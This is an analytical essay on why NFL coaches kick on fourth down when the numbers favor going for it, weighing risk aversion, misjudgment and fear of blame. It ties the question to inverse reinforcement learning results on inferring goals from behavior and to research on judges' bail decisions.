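The receiving team's choice between returning a kickoff and taking a touchback is evidence against this view. Returns ended just beyond the 26-yard line on average, about six yards better than a touchback, but the returner lost the ball on 2% of them. Teams ran the ball out about three times for every two touchbacks. Hough thinks they should have done so more often, while Urschel and Zhuang conclude that coaches were not excessively cautious in this case. The player who catches the ball often makes the decision, so the figures may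 not measure the coach's caution.

Urschel and Zhuang fitted these choices with prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. They estimated a risk coefficient of 0.66, and any value below 1 means that each extra point matters less than the one before. Their estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient was 1.55, which means that a loss weighs about one and a half times as much as an equal gain. They describe coaches as modestly averse to both risk and loss, and suggest that this may explain coaches' conservative choices in general.

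Dislike of risk probably explains only some of the departures. In a team's own half, where a success gains about as much as a failure loses, a loss weight of 1.55 raises the required chance of success from about 50% to 61%. That would justify kicking with 2 or more yards to go, and on a long fourth and 1. But with Romer's figures, a coach with both coefficients would still go for it on fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, and also at the goal line. This test is rough because it applies numbers estimated from points on kickoffs to the chance of winning, but a loss weight of 1.55 is well below three.

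According to Hough, Zhuang wrote that coaches' deviations probably came partly from their attitude to risk and partly from "imperfect optimization". The prospect-theory coefficients don't separate the two. A coach who underestimates how often a surprise onside kick works will avoid it just as a loss-averse coach does.

### Telling risk aversion from misjudgment

Goff and Locke tried to separate these explanations for fourth-down decisions. Using twelve seasons of data, compared with Romer's three, they confirmed his finding that coaches depart from the choices that would maximize points or wins. They then estimated forecast errors (the differences between predicted and actual results) for points and wins, along with the related risk premiums (the average return someone gives up for less uncertainty). They also used regressions to see what influenced coaches' decisions.

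Their conclusion that risk aversion explains a substantial part of the gap is the most direct support for the view that coaches dislike risk. It goes further than Romer, who left the question open, but misjudgment could still explain the rest of the gap.

This view is hard to test because play-by-play records show what coaches chose but not what they believed. Suppose a coach punts on fourth and 1 and gives up two percentage points of win probability. If he knew the odds, he gave up those points to avoid a gamble. If he thought the attempt would succeed only a third of the time, he believed he was giving up nothing, and no preference about risk was involved. The records look the same in both cases, so the size of the loss can't show whether he was avoiding risk or misjudging the odds.

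Coaches' choices over time might show whether they are making a mistake or dislike risk. Better data should gradually correct a misjudgment, as Romer predicted, but a coach who dislikes the gamble should keep punting.

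## Did coaches change once the numbers were available?

Romer suggested that later changes in football strategy could show whether coaches make mistakes or dislike risk. Trial and error, more data and formal analysis should reduce mistakes, but they should not change choices that come from a dislike of risk. Some AI methods use a similar idea to infer a learner's goal from how its behavior improves.

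The argument that coaches are too cautious on fourth down has been available to the league since 1978, when Carter and Machol published "Optimal Strategies on Fourth Down". theScore's *Why NFL teams are making smarter fourth-down decisions* calls it the first study of the subject. Carter told theScore that the study grew out of Machol's hunch that teams close to the goal line were wrong to kick field goals on fourth and 1. Machol's reasons were much the same as those Romer later gave about fourth and goal on the 2. The paper found the same general caution that Romer did, and so did a 1998 book, *The Hidden Game of Football*.

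### The record

Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* gives league totals at ten-year intervals. The league had fewer teams in 1994 and plays a longer season now, so the table also shows attempts per game for both teams combined.

| Season | Attempts | Attempts per game | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 1.8 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 1.8 | 46% |
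| 2024 | 766 | 2.8 | 57% |

Coaches were, if anything, slightly more cautious in 2014 than in 1994, although by 2014 Carter and Machol's paper was 36 years old and Romer's had circulated for more than a decade. Over the next ten years, the rate at which coaches went for it on fourth down rose by 60%.

Attempts were still rising in 2025, when teams averaged a record 30.75, according to PFF, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. PFF appears to count more plays as attempts than Fox does, so its figures can't be added to the table, but they show a similar trend. The 2026 season had not finished by early December, so it has no comparable total yet.

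Totals can mislead because teams may have faced more fourth downs that suited an attempt. Rates on short fourth downs are less affected by this. On fourth and 1 or 2, teams went for it 32% of the time from 2000 to 2017 and 45% of the time in 2018, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by theScore. *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (NFL Football Operations, 2020) reports that, outside high-leverage situations, teams went for it on 26.2% of fourth downs with five yards or fewer to go in 2019, the highest rate in at least two decades. On fourth and 1, the rate rose from 42% in 2014 to 71% in 2024, according to Fox Sports.

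Coaches also began to go for it on fourth down from parts of the field where they had rarely done so. In 1994, teams across the league went for it a total of nine times from inside their own 40-yard line before the fourth quarter. In 2024, they did so 67 times. Punts from inside the opponent's 40 fell from 93 to 15.

### The gap that remains

The rise supports Romer's prediction only if it brought coaches closer to the benchmark. It clearly did on fourth and 1 in the opponent's half, where going for it is nearly always the best choice according to public models. Teams went for it there 70% of the time in 2014 and 88% in 2024.

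Progress near the goal line was slower. Sharp Football Analysis examined fourth and goal from 2016 to 2018. On the 1-yard line, going for it was always the better choice under its model, and teams did so 81% of the time, compared with about half in Romer's data. On the 2, going for it was the better choice 75% of the time, and teams did so in 27% of 59 cases. Romer's coaches had kicked all nine times from there, but even if coaches had already been going for it 27% of the time, nine straight kicks would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

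The league's tracking data give the best measure of the gap across the whole field. In the first nine weeks of 2021, *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021) counted 268 fourth downs on which going for it was better by at least two percentage points of win probability. Teams went for it on 147 of them, or 55%, the highest share since the series began in 2016. Romer's figure of about 10% is not directly comparable, because it covered only first quarters and included every fourth down on which going for it was even slightly better. The league's model uses exact distances, so the rounding error that Lopez found can't explain why teams kicked the other 121 times.

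A year later, theScore reported that in the fourth quarter coaches still went for it only half as often as Ben Baldwin's model recommended, and that they fell further short earlier in games. PFF found that from 2021 to 2025, teams' choices matched its model's between 72% (Dallas) and 81% (Buffalo) of the time. Those figures make coaches look better than they should, because they include all the fourth downs on which every team kicks and kicking is the right choice.

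Coaches leaned toward kicking even on fourth downs that Baldwin's model rated a toss-up. Teams went for it on 16.8% of these plays in 2019 and 18.1% in 2020, by theScore's count. A coach who cared only about winning would have no reason to prefer the kick on these plays, unless the model was missing something.

### Better offenses and new rules

Coaches might have gone for it more often without changing how they made decisions, if going for it had become a better choice. Romer noted that when offenses improve, having the ball is worth more, which favors going for it. If this explains the increase, the rate should rise with offensive strength, but coaches should choose as they did before whenever the predicted gain is the same.

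Teams did get better at fourth downs. Their success rate on fourth and 1 rose from 65% in 2014 to 71% in 2024, and this probably understates the improvement. Lopez's tracking data showed that coaches used to favor fourth-and-1 attempts when the ball was only inches short. Going for it more often on the longer ones should have lowered the success rate.

The league totals support the same conclusion. If the kinds of attempts teams were already making in 2014 had still succeeded 46% of the time in 2024, the 315 extra attempts would have needed a success rate of about 73%, higher than teams achieved even on fourth and 1. So teams must also have improved at the kinds of attempts they were already making, or chosen them better.

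An improvement of this size could change a coach's choices even if the coach had learned nothing and had the same attitude to risk as before. On fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, with a 64% chance of success, a coach had to count losses about 2.8 times as heavily as gains for a kick to be worthwhile. At 72%, the success rate for fourth and 1 in the opponent's half in 2024, that figure rises to about 4.0. A coach who counts losses 3 times as heavily as gains would therefore have kicked under the old odds but would go for it under the new ones.

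The timing fits less well, because offenses had been weakening for several years while coaches grew bolder. NFL Football Operations' *Dynamic kickoff making leaguewide impact on offense through week 4* (2025) reports that the average team gained 359.0 yards a game in 2020 but only 337.4 in 2024. That was still more than in the early 2000s, when the average was below 320. Yards per game are only a rough measure of how well teams gain one yard when they need it.

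The 2024 kickoff rules may have helped a little. Teams kick off after a touchdown or a field goal but not after a failed attempt, so anything that helps the receiving team makes both kinds of score worth less and leaves the value of failing alone. If the new rules gave the receiving team five extra yards, worth about 0.3 points on Romer's curve, the break-even probability on fourth and goal on the 2 would fall from 18% to

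$$p^* = \frac{2.1-1.5}{6.1-1.5} \approx 13\%.$$

But rules introduced in 2024 can't explain a jump in 2018.

The most useful evidence compares decisions with the same predicted gain in different years. The documentation for nfl4th, the software behind Baldwin's model, does this for 2014 and 2020, leaving out teams with less than a 20% chance of winning. It concludes that coaches were following the recommendations more closely in 2020. If the model accounts for changes in the game, better offenses can't explain that shift.

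Analysts' advice has shifted as well. The *New York Times* launched a fourth-down bot in 2013. A later model, nfl4th, recommends going for it more often than the bot did, apparently because the bot assumed that a successful attempt gains only the yards needed. A coach who had followed the bot perfectly would look too cautious by nfl4th's standard, so part of any measured gap between coaches' choices and a model's recommendations comes from differences between models.

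### New coaches or changed minds

The league could also have grown bolder without any coach changing his attitude to risk, if owners replaced departing coaches with bolder ones. About a fifth of head coaches left each year in Romer's data, and at that rate only about one team in ten would have the same coach after a decade.

There are signs that newer head coaches are more willing to go for it on fourth down. In 2021, his second season with the Cleveland Browns, Kevin Stefanski went for it on 12 of 13 clear opportunities, the highest rate in the league. Brandon Staley of the Los Angeles Chargers, in his first season, did so on 10 of 14. Assistants may also pick up this willingness from the head coaches they work for. Ben Johnson of the Chicago Bears used to work for Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions, who is famous for going for it. *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (Smith, 2026)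 reported in October 2026 that Johnson was doing so even more than Campbell.

Coaching turnover is too slow to explain the jump in 2018, though, so some coaches who kept their jobs must have changed. Suppose a fifth of coaches were new that season and the rest didn't change. To lift the league's rate on fourth and 1 or 2 from 32% to 45%, the newcomers would have had to go for it 65 percentage points more often than the coaches they replaced, which means on nearly every such play. The 32% is an average over 18 seasons, and the rate had probably risen somewhat before 2018. But even if it had reached 40%, the newcomers would have had to go for it 25 points more often.

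Vic Fangio of the Denver Broncos is the clearest example of a coach who changed. He ranked last on Football Outsiders' aggressiveness index in 2020, according to theScore. Halfway through 2021, he was tied for second in the league's figures for how often coaches went for it when they clearly should, at 71%. Sean Payton of the New Orleans Saints went for it in 8 of the 13 short-yardage situations where it was recommended in 2020, and in all six in the first half of 2021. Detroit Sports Nation reports that Arthur Smith of the Atlanta Falcons rose from 0.89 on the Football Outsiders index in 2021 to 1.51 in 2022.

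These samples are small, and a coach's situation can change at the same time as his views. *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* suggests that Payton was more willing to gamble because his star quarterback had just retired. Other coaches hardly changed. Sean McVay of the Los Angeles Rams was the third most conservative coach from 2018 to 2020, and by the middle of 2021 he had given up more win probability on fourth down than any other coach.

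### Learning

If coaches changed because they discovered they had been making a mistake, their choices should have moved toward the benchmark, most of all where the benchmark is clearest, and stopped when they reached it. The evidence fits the first part of this prediction well. The gap narrowed most on fourth and 1 in the opponent's half, where the case for going for it is strong. Sandholtz and colleagues likewise found that coaches' apparent tolerance for risk rose more in the opponent's half than in their own.

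Although the long delay is awkward for this view, one explanation is that few coaches read economics journals, and the results of their own games were much too noisy for them to learn the same lesson. theScore credits the change largely to the analytics departments that every team now has. A coach who would not have seen the calculation in 1978 or 2005 may now work with someone whose job is to show it to him.

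Coaches seem to have learned a fairly crude lesson, "go for it more", rather than the calculation behind it. Brill and colleagues modeled coaches' typical choices using 94,786 fourth downs since 1999, treating 2018 onward as a separate era. They found that the bookmakers' forecast had almost no influence on what coaches did, although it should matter. Late in a close game, for example, a favorite sometimes has more reason than an underdog to go for it, and a coach who had absorbed the calculation would adjust for this.

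If coaches were learning, they also did so unevenly. After the 2024 season, NBC Sports described a split between old-school coaches who had no use for fourth-down data and others who followed it almost without question. PFF thinks the Bears and the Arizona Cardinals attempted too many fourth downs between 2021 and 2025.

### Cover

The same calculations that could teach a coach the better choice could also protect him from blame. If a coach already knew he should go for it on fourth down but kicked to avoid blame, he would start going for it once owners and reporters accepted the numbers as a defense. This reading predicts that coaches change when the public accepts fourth-down models, regardless of what they privately knew before, and that they stay cautious where blame is still likely.

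A small drop in the blame for failing could change a coach's decision. By Romer's figures, on fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, a coach who looks after his own interests and gets no extra credit for success will kick if the blame for failing is as bad for him as losing more than about 7% of a win. If the blame fell from 10% of a win to 5%, he would go for it, even though his goals and his estimate of the odds hadn't changed.

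Public opinion did shift. On the night of Belichick's failed attempt in 2009, the analyst Brian Burke defended the call with a calculation, and the *New York Times* picked up the piece. Burke later said the play brought analytics a kind of attention it had never had. The *Times* introduced its bot in 2013. By 2021, win-probability models had reached national broadcasts, including NBC's Sunday night game, as PFF points out.

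But the old attitude persisted. In September 2021, John Harbaugh's Baltimore Ravens led Kansas City by a point with 1:05 left and faced fourth and 1 on their own 43. Going for it was the better choice by 18 percentage points in Baldwin's model and by 22.6 in the league's. NBC announcer Al Michaels said, "You don't dare." The Ravens got the yard and won, and Michaels's colleague Cris Collinsworth praised Harbaugh's guts. theScore observes that people would have discussed the same correct choice very differently if it had failed.

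Some evidence suggests that blame still mattered in 2020. When going for it on fourth down would have added two to four percentage points of win probability, coaches did so more often if they were far ahead or far behind. The nfl4th documentation attributes this to blame, since a failure in a lopsided game is less likely to decide the result. A coach who merely underestimated his chances would have no obvious reason to become more accurate in lopsided games. But a coach who dislikes swings in his chance of winning might show the same pattern, because one play usually moves that chance less in a lopsided game. One season's data also can't show that blame had come to matter less.

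The timing doesn't favor cover over learning, either. A respectable public defense of going for it existed by 2009, but attempts were still flat in 2014. The cover view fits this record only if owners and fans took several years to accept the defense, and the learning view fits only if coaches took several years to hear the argument.

### A bold coach who doesn't study the numbers

On October 25, 2026, the Lions were tied with Green Bay with 4:53 left and had fourth and 1 on their own 24-yard line. Their coach, Dan Campbell, went for it. *Dan Campbell* (Michael David Smith, NBC Sports, 2026) quotes him as saying he expected to get the yard and knew the Lions would get the ball back if they didn't. Smith also reports that Campbell said a few days later that he doesn't "do a big study on fourth downs" and called it "just what I believe in".

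Campbell often chooses what the models recommend. He made all six of the short-yardage attempts that the league's model recommended in the first half of 2021. SideLion Report's *Analytics fully back how aggressive Dan Campbell is on fourth down* finds that the numbers usually support his decisions, even though he relies as much on feel and on belief in his players as on the numbers. If that's right, much of his agreement with the models comes from a taste for boldness that happens to favor the same choices. A to Z Sports' *The Lions are likely about to be more aggressive than ever* also quotes Aaron Schatz, who compiles an aggressiveness index for the analytics company FTN, as writing that Campbell sometimes goes for it when the models favor kicking.

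What a coach tells reporters is weak evidence of how he decides, and a coach who hasn't done a big study himself may have a staff that does one. But Campbell's example shows how a league could move toward the benchmark without its coaches correcting any mistake, because some of them might copy bold coaches they admire. Doug Pederson, among the boldest coaches in the league, won the Super Bowl with the Philadelphia Eagles in February 2018, and attempts on short fourth downs jumped the next season.

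### Fixed preferences and mistakes

The change is strong evidence against the view that a fixed dislike of risk explains most of the old caution. Coaches went for it more often in 2020 than in 2014 at the same predicted gain, and the league changed faster than the hiring of new coaches could explain. On fourth and 1 in the opponent's half, teams kicked 30% of the time in 2014 and 12% in 2024, although better odds of success account for some of the drop. A lasting dislike of risk could still explain many of the remaining kicks, including those on nearly half of the clear opportunities to go for it in 2021.

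The change is much weaker evidence that coaches had been making mistakes. Romer's test was between mistakes and a fixed preference about risk, but the choice that serves a hidden objective can change even when the objective doesn't. A coach who wanted above all to keep his job might have been right to punt in 2004 and right to go for it in 2024. To distinguish him from a coach who had learned from the calculations, we would need a period in which coaches had them and the public didn't, or the reverse. But Baldwin published his model's code, so coaches, owners and reporters could all see the same numbers.

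## Why the same choices fit several explanations

Some explanations of a coach's caution predict exactly the same choices, so more records of coaches' choices would do little to distinguish a coach who learned the odds from one who stopped fearing blame. A theorem from AI research shows how general this problem is.

### Three explanations in three situations

Suppose a coach kicks when going for it would give his team a better chance of winning. Let $p$ be the chance that going for it succeeds, $b$ the break-even probability, and $g$ the amount by which going for it raises the chance of winning. Three simple explanations for the kick each have one adjustable number.

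- The coach wants to win but underestimates his chances. A kick looks at least as good to him if he thinks the chance of success is $b$ or less.
- The coach knows the odds but minds a fall in his chance of winning more than he likes an equal rise. He kicks if he weighs losses at least $\frac{p(1-b)}{(1-p)b}$ times as heavily as gains.
- The coach knows the odds and weighs gains and losses equally, but expects people to blame him for a failure. He kicks if the blame costs him at least $\frac{g}{1-p}$ of a win.

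The table applies these conditions to the three short-distance situations for which Romer gives all the necessary figures. It is only an illustration with rounded numbers, and it uses the weights on losses calculated earlier.

| Situation | Highest believed chance that justifies a kick | Lowest weight on losses | Lowest cost of blame | What teams did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and 1, opponent's 35 to 40 | 39% (actual 64%) | 2.8 | 0.07 of a win | Kicked about half the time |
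| Fourth and goal on the 2 | 18% (actual 45%) | 3.7 | 0.055 of a win | Kicked all nine times |
| Fourth and goal on the 1 | 16% (actual 62%) | 8.6 | 0.13 of a win | Kicked about half the time |

A coach's choice in any one of these situations fits all three explanations. A coach who kicks on fourth and 1 may think that going for it has a 35% chance of success, or weigh losses three times as heavily as gains, or expect a failed attempt to hurt him as much as losing 8% of a win.

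A single number is harder to fit to all three situations. If every coach counted the blame for a failure as a loss of 0.07 of a win, coaches would be undecided on fourth and 1 and would kick from the 2, much as they did. But they would all go for it from the 1, where about half of them kicked. Coaches could differ in how much blame they expect, but about half would have to put it between 0.055 and 0.07 and the other half above 0.13, with almost nobody in between, which would be an odd pattern.

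A fixed weight on losses fits the choices less well. Anyone who weighs losses heavily enough to kick from the 2 would also kick on fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, so kicks should be no more common from the 2. If coaches kicked half the time from both places, nine kicks in a row from the 2 would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries.

Misjudgment has a similar problem as an explanation. For it to account for their choices, coaches would have to underestimate their chances by 25 percentage points on fourth and 1, 27 points at the 2-yard line and 46 points at the 1-yard line. A coach who was 30 points too pessimistic everywhere would still go for it from the 1-yard line.

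Each explanation fits the choices again if its number can vary with field position. Coaches may be especially pessimistic near the goal line, where the defense has less ground to cover. They may especially hate to give up three nearly certain points there, or expect more blame for doing so. All of these are plausible, and each fits perfectly because three adjustable numbers can always match three situations. Sandholtz and colleagues had the same problem when they let their quantile vary across three regions of the field. Some of the poor fit with a single number may also be an accident of the data, since there are only nine kicks and the recorded distances are rounded.

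### Three coaches who always agree

Requiring the number to stay the same everywhere would rule out some versions of each explanation, but it would not tell us which explanation is right. Let $S$, $K$ and $F$ be the chances of winning after a success, a kick and a failure. A coach who weighs losses $\lambda$ times as heavily as gains goes for it when

$$p\,(S-K) > \lambda\,(1-p)\,(K-F).$$

Another coach weighs gains and losses equally but is too pessimistic. He divides the true odds of success by $\lambda$, so with a $\lambda$ of 2.8, he mistakes a 64% chance for a 39% one. If we put his mistaken odds into the ordinary rule for maximizing the chance of winning, we get the same inequality.

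A third coach knows the odds and weighs gains and losses equally, but people blame him in proportion to the damage. If a failure leaves his team 4 percentage points worse off than a kick would have, the blame adds $(\lambda - 1) \times 4$ points to his loss. In general, his total loss from failing is $\lambda(K-F)$, so he follows the same inequality.

These three coaches would make the same call on every fourth down, but the pessimist is making a mistake, while the other two have hidden objectives. No amount of play-by-play data would be enough to distinguish them, even if it recorded the exact distance and the true odds.

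### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. These methods usually assume that people either choose the best action or make random errors but choose better actions more often. But people also make systematic errors, so an AI system that watches them has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

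Armstrong and Mindermann describe this with three objects. The policy, $\pi$, is what a person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, $R$, scores each action in each situation according to what the person wants. The planner, $p$ (no longer the chance of success), is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill and all their biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behavior if

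$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They also suppose that the AI system already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. Even then, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$.

A coach's record is therefore compatible with wanting to win, to keep his job, to lose, or even to have the ball land on an even-numbered yard line. The strange goals require strange planners, but the coach's behavior doesn't rule those out. An AI system that tries to serve the coach could go badly wrong. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the coach's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its regret could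 be at least half of the worst possible.

A milder ambiguity exists even when people are perfectly rational. In the standard model, choices reveal only differences in value between options, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. There are also far more unknowns than observations. In a simplified game with 99 situations and three options in each, a coach's habits amount to 198 independent choice frequencies, but a full description of his rewards, beliefs and patience takes 29,602 numbers by Rawat and Rust's formula. They point out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it will fit any behavior perfectly.

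Observing the same person in different environments can reduce this milder ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions' consequences differ enough between them. This doesn't work when the planner is also unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function can match the person's choices in both environments.

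### Why simplicity does not pick the true pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that this preference doesn't eliminate a planner that just contains a list of everything the coach does, even though it seems like it should.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then consider three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate.

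1. The planner always follows the coach's actual habits, and the reward is zero for everything.
2. The planner perfectly picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing whatever the coach does and 0 for anything else.
3. The planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing whatever the coach does and 0 for anything else.

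The shortest program that produces a compatible pair can be extended to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. One more instruction runs the pair's planner on its reward function, which gives the coach's policy, and a few more turn that policy into a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

A similar trick reverses the coach's goal. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function and then does what $p$ would do. Since the two minus signs cancel,

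$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The choices of a coach who wants to win and is fairly good at it also fit a coach who wants to lose and is very bad at it. Written as math, the second description is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a goal to its exact opposite.

This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that gives any chosen pair a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch why counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help.

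The argument so far shows that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest. A search for simplicity would reject the true pair only if the true pair is noticeably longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. They observe that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors despite centuries of trying.

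These points show that the true account is long, but it could still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. A coach's habits come from his actual beliefs and desires, so describing those may take less space than generating the habits any other way. The degenerate pairs contain the habits, so they would then be slightly longer than the true pair. But the difference would be only a few instructions, and a different programming language might reverse it. Simplicity is therefore a poor basis for identifying the true pair, although it is unproven that the simplest pair is the wrong one.

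With the three coaches who always agree, simplicity is no help at all. Each explanation needs one number, and it is the same number.

### What an AI system could still learn

The theorem doesn't prevent an AI system from predicting what people will do, because a system that knew a coach's whole policy could predict every punt without knowing what he wanted. The theorem becomes a problem when the system has to act on his behalf. If he punts by mistake, the system should go for it. But if he punts to keep his job, going for it could lose him that job, which he values more than a slightly better chance of winning.

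Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, complains that readers tend to misread the result as irrelevant in practice or as a reason to doubt that we can know anything. He argues that more data would not solve the problem by itself, even if it included everything people have written about their own biases. Writing and speaking are also behavior, and a system could treat them as things people do for effect. When Brian Billick told reporters that he could imagine the criticism a failed attempt would have brought, he may have been explaining why he kicked or looking for sympathy.

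Examining how someone makes decisions can help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure Alice follows, we could check whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

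That works only if we know which part of the procedure represents what she expects. In a talk about the result, Armstrong described having a complete diagram of an agent's design, but without labels. The agent's knowledge and preferences both feed into its choices, so someone looking at the diagram could mistake one for the other.

Inferring a goal from behavior therefore requires some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions" when observation alone can't supply them. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

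### Whether modest assumptions are enough

The necessary assumptions may be modest. Nobody seriously thinks that football coaches are trying to lose. If we assume that people usually want something sensible and are fairly good at getting it, most of the absurd pairs disappear. Armstrong and Mindermann are open to this view, and hope that a few assumptions and enough data will rule out the rest.

In the good case Armstrong describes, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and an AI system learns the distinction from them well enough to pick up the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the bad case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them, and the system makes large errors as soon as it moves beyond its examples. More intelligence would not fix this, because the categories themselves would be unclear.

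In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how much modest assumptions help in inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. They simulated agents moving around small maps that contained good and bad squares. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and each type also had a version that made random errors. Shah and colleagues then trained a neural network to infer the agents' planner and rewards from 8,000 examples of their behavior. They scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing them, as a share of the maximum possible.

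The network assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every map. It averaged 86% of the best possible result when it also started by assuming that agents are close to optimal, but under 3% without that starting assumption. Yet the version without it better predicted what all twelve types of agent would do on new maps. For a perfect planner, for example, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that had learned the rewards far better. A model can therefore predict behavior well and still be almost entirely wrong about the goal.

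These results partly support the reply, because one mild assumption turned a useless answer into a fairly good one. But the agents were simulated, and the researchers had built them to seek particular squares and mostly to be good at reaching them. Shah and colleagues also found that errors from using a neural network as the planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Applied to coaches, the same assumptions would rule out one who wants to lose, but not the pessimist, the one who dislikes losses or the one who fears blame. Those three all plan the same way in every situation, and all are close to optimal, since Romer estimates that excessive caution lowers a team's chance of winning a game by only about two percentage points. To choose between them, we need a more specific assumption, such as that professional coaches know how often a play gains one yard. That may be true, but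 it is close to what the two sides disagree about.

A wrong assumption can also be worse than admitting ignorance, because it can give a definite but wrong answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. It also concludes that no simple model is likely to fully capture how people's preferences lead to their behavior.

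### What the football studies assumed

Research on fourth downs and related decisions has reached definite conclusions by making assumptions about part of the problem. The table lists the assumptions that matter most for each conclusion.

| Study | What its conclusion depends on | What it could then infer |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | Winning is the right standard, and third-down results show the odds on fourth down | How far coaches' choices fall short of winning |
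| Adams's game-theoretic model | Both teams choose their plays so that neither could gain by changing | Whether fourth downs are harder than third downs |
| Lefgren and colleagues | A narrow win and a narrow loss say almost the same about a coach's strategy | That coaches react too much to results |
| Owens and Roach, on job security | Insecure coaches don't differ from secure ones in other ways that would make them kick | That fear for their jobs makes coaches cautious |
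| Urschel and Zhuang | Coaches know the odds and value points as prospect theory describes | How heavily coaches weigh losses |
| Goff and Locke | Forecast errors and risk premiums can separate misjudgment from dislike of risk | How much of the gap comes from dislike of risk |
| Sandholtz and colleagues | Coaches make the best choice for some quantile of the possible results | How much risk coaches tolerate |

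The assumption behind Lefgren and colleagues' result is fairly safe. It is much less safe to assume that coaches know the odds, or that they always make the best choice for some objective.

Different assumptions can lead to different explanations of the same choice. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed they wanted only to win each game and put some restrictions on what they could believe. The researchers could then infer from the players' serves what they believed about their chances. If we treated coaches the same way, we would infer from a kick on fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40 that the coach put his chance of converting at 39% or less. A coach who knew that the chance was 64% but dreaded failing would appear not to know the odds. If we assumed instead that the coach knew the odds, as studies of risk aversion often do, a coach who was wrong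 about them would appear to dislike risk.

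## Evidence that can separate the two: judges, doctors and people who reconsider

Researchers studying football had to assume a good deal about what coaches know or want. Those studying other experts have sometimes assumed less, because they have information that play-by-play records lack. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and medical records show which untested patients later fell ill. In a laboratory, an experimenter can ask people whether they stand by a choice. The impossibility result still applies, since each of these studies relies on some assumption about people's goals, but the assumptions are specific enough to argue about.

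### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Under the rules, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant, if released, will fail to appear in court. The decision therefore depends on a prediction, and a statistical model can make the same prediction from the defendant's record.

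Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict whether defendants would return to court if released, and compared it with the judges. As with every punt, nobody knows what would have happened under the other choice. Researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. If judges jail people who seem unreliable in the courtroom, released defendants will be more likely to return than jailed ones with the same record, and an algorithm trained on the released group will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

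Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges get similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The researchers know which of the lenient judge's 80 missed court. They can remove the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if those defendants had been jailed, and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. If fewer of the remaining 70 missed court, the algorithm identified risky defendants better than the strict judge did. A judge may be strict on principle, and comparing at the same release rate avoids counting that as an error.

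Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in a simulation that the algorithm could cut crime, here mainly failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

A judge might have released some of these people for a good reason that had nothing to do with their risk. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias, because the algorithm predicts one outcome but the judge may care about others, such as violent crime or racial inequality. They checked the goals they could measure and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. They could not check goals that the records don't capture,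 such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job by going to jail.

### A test for mistakes

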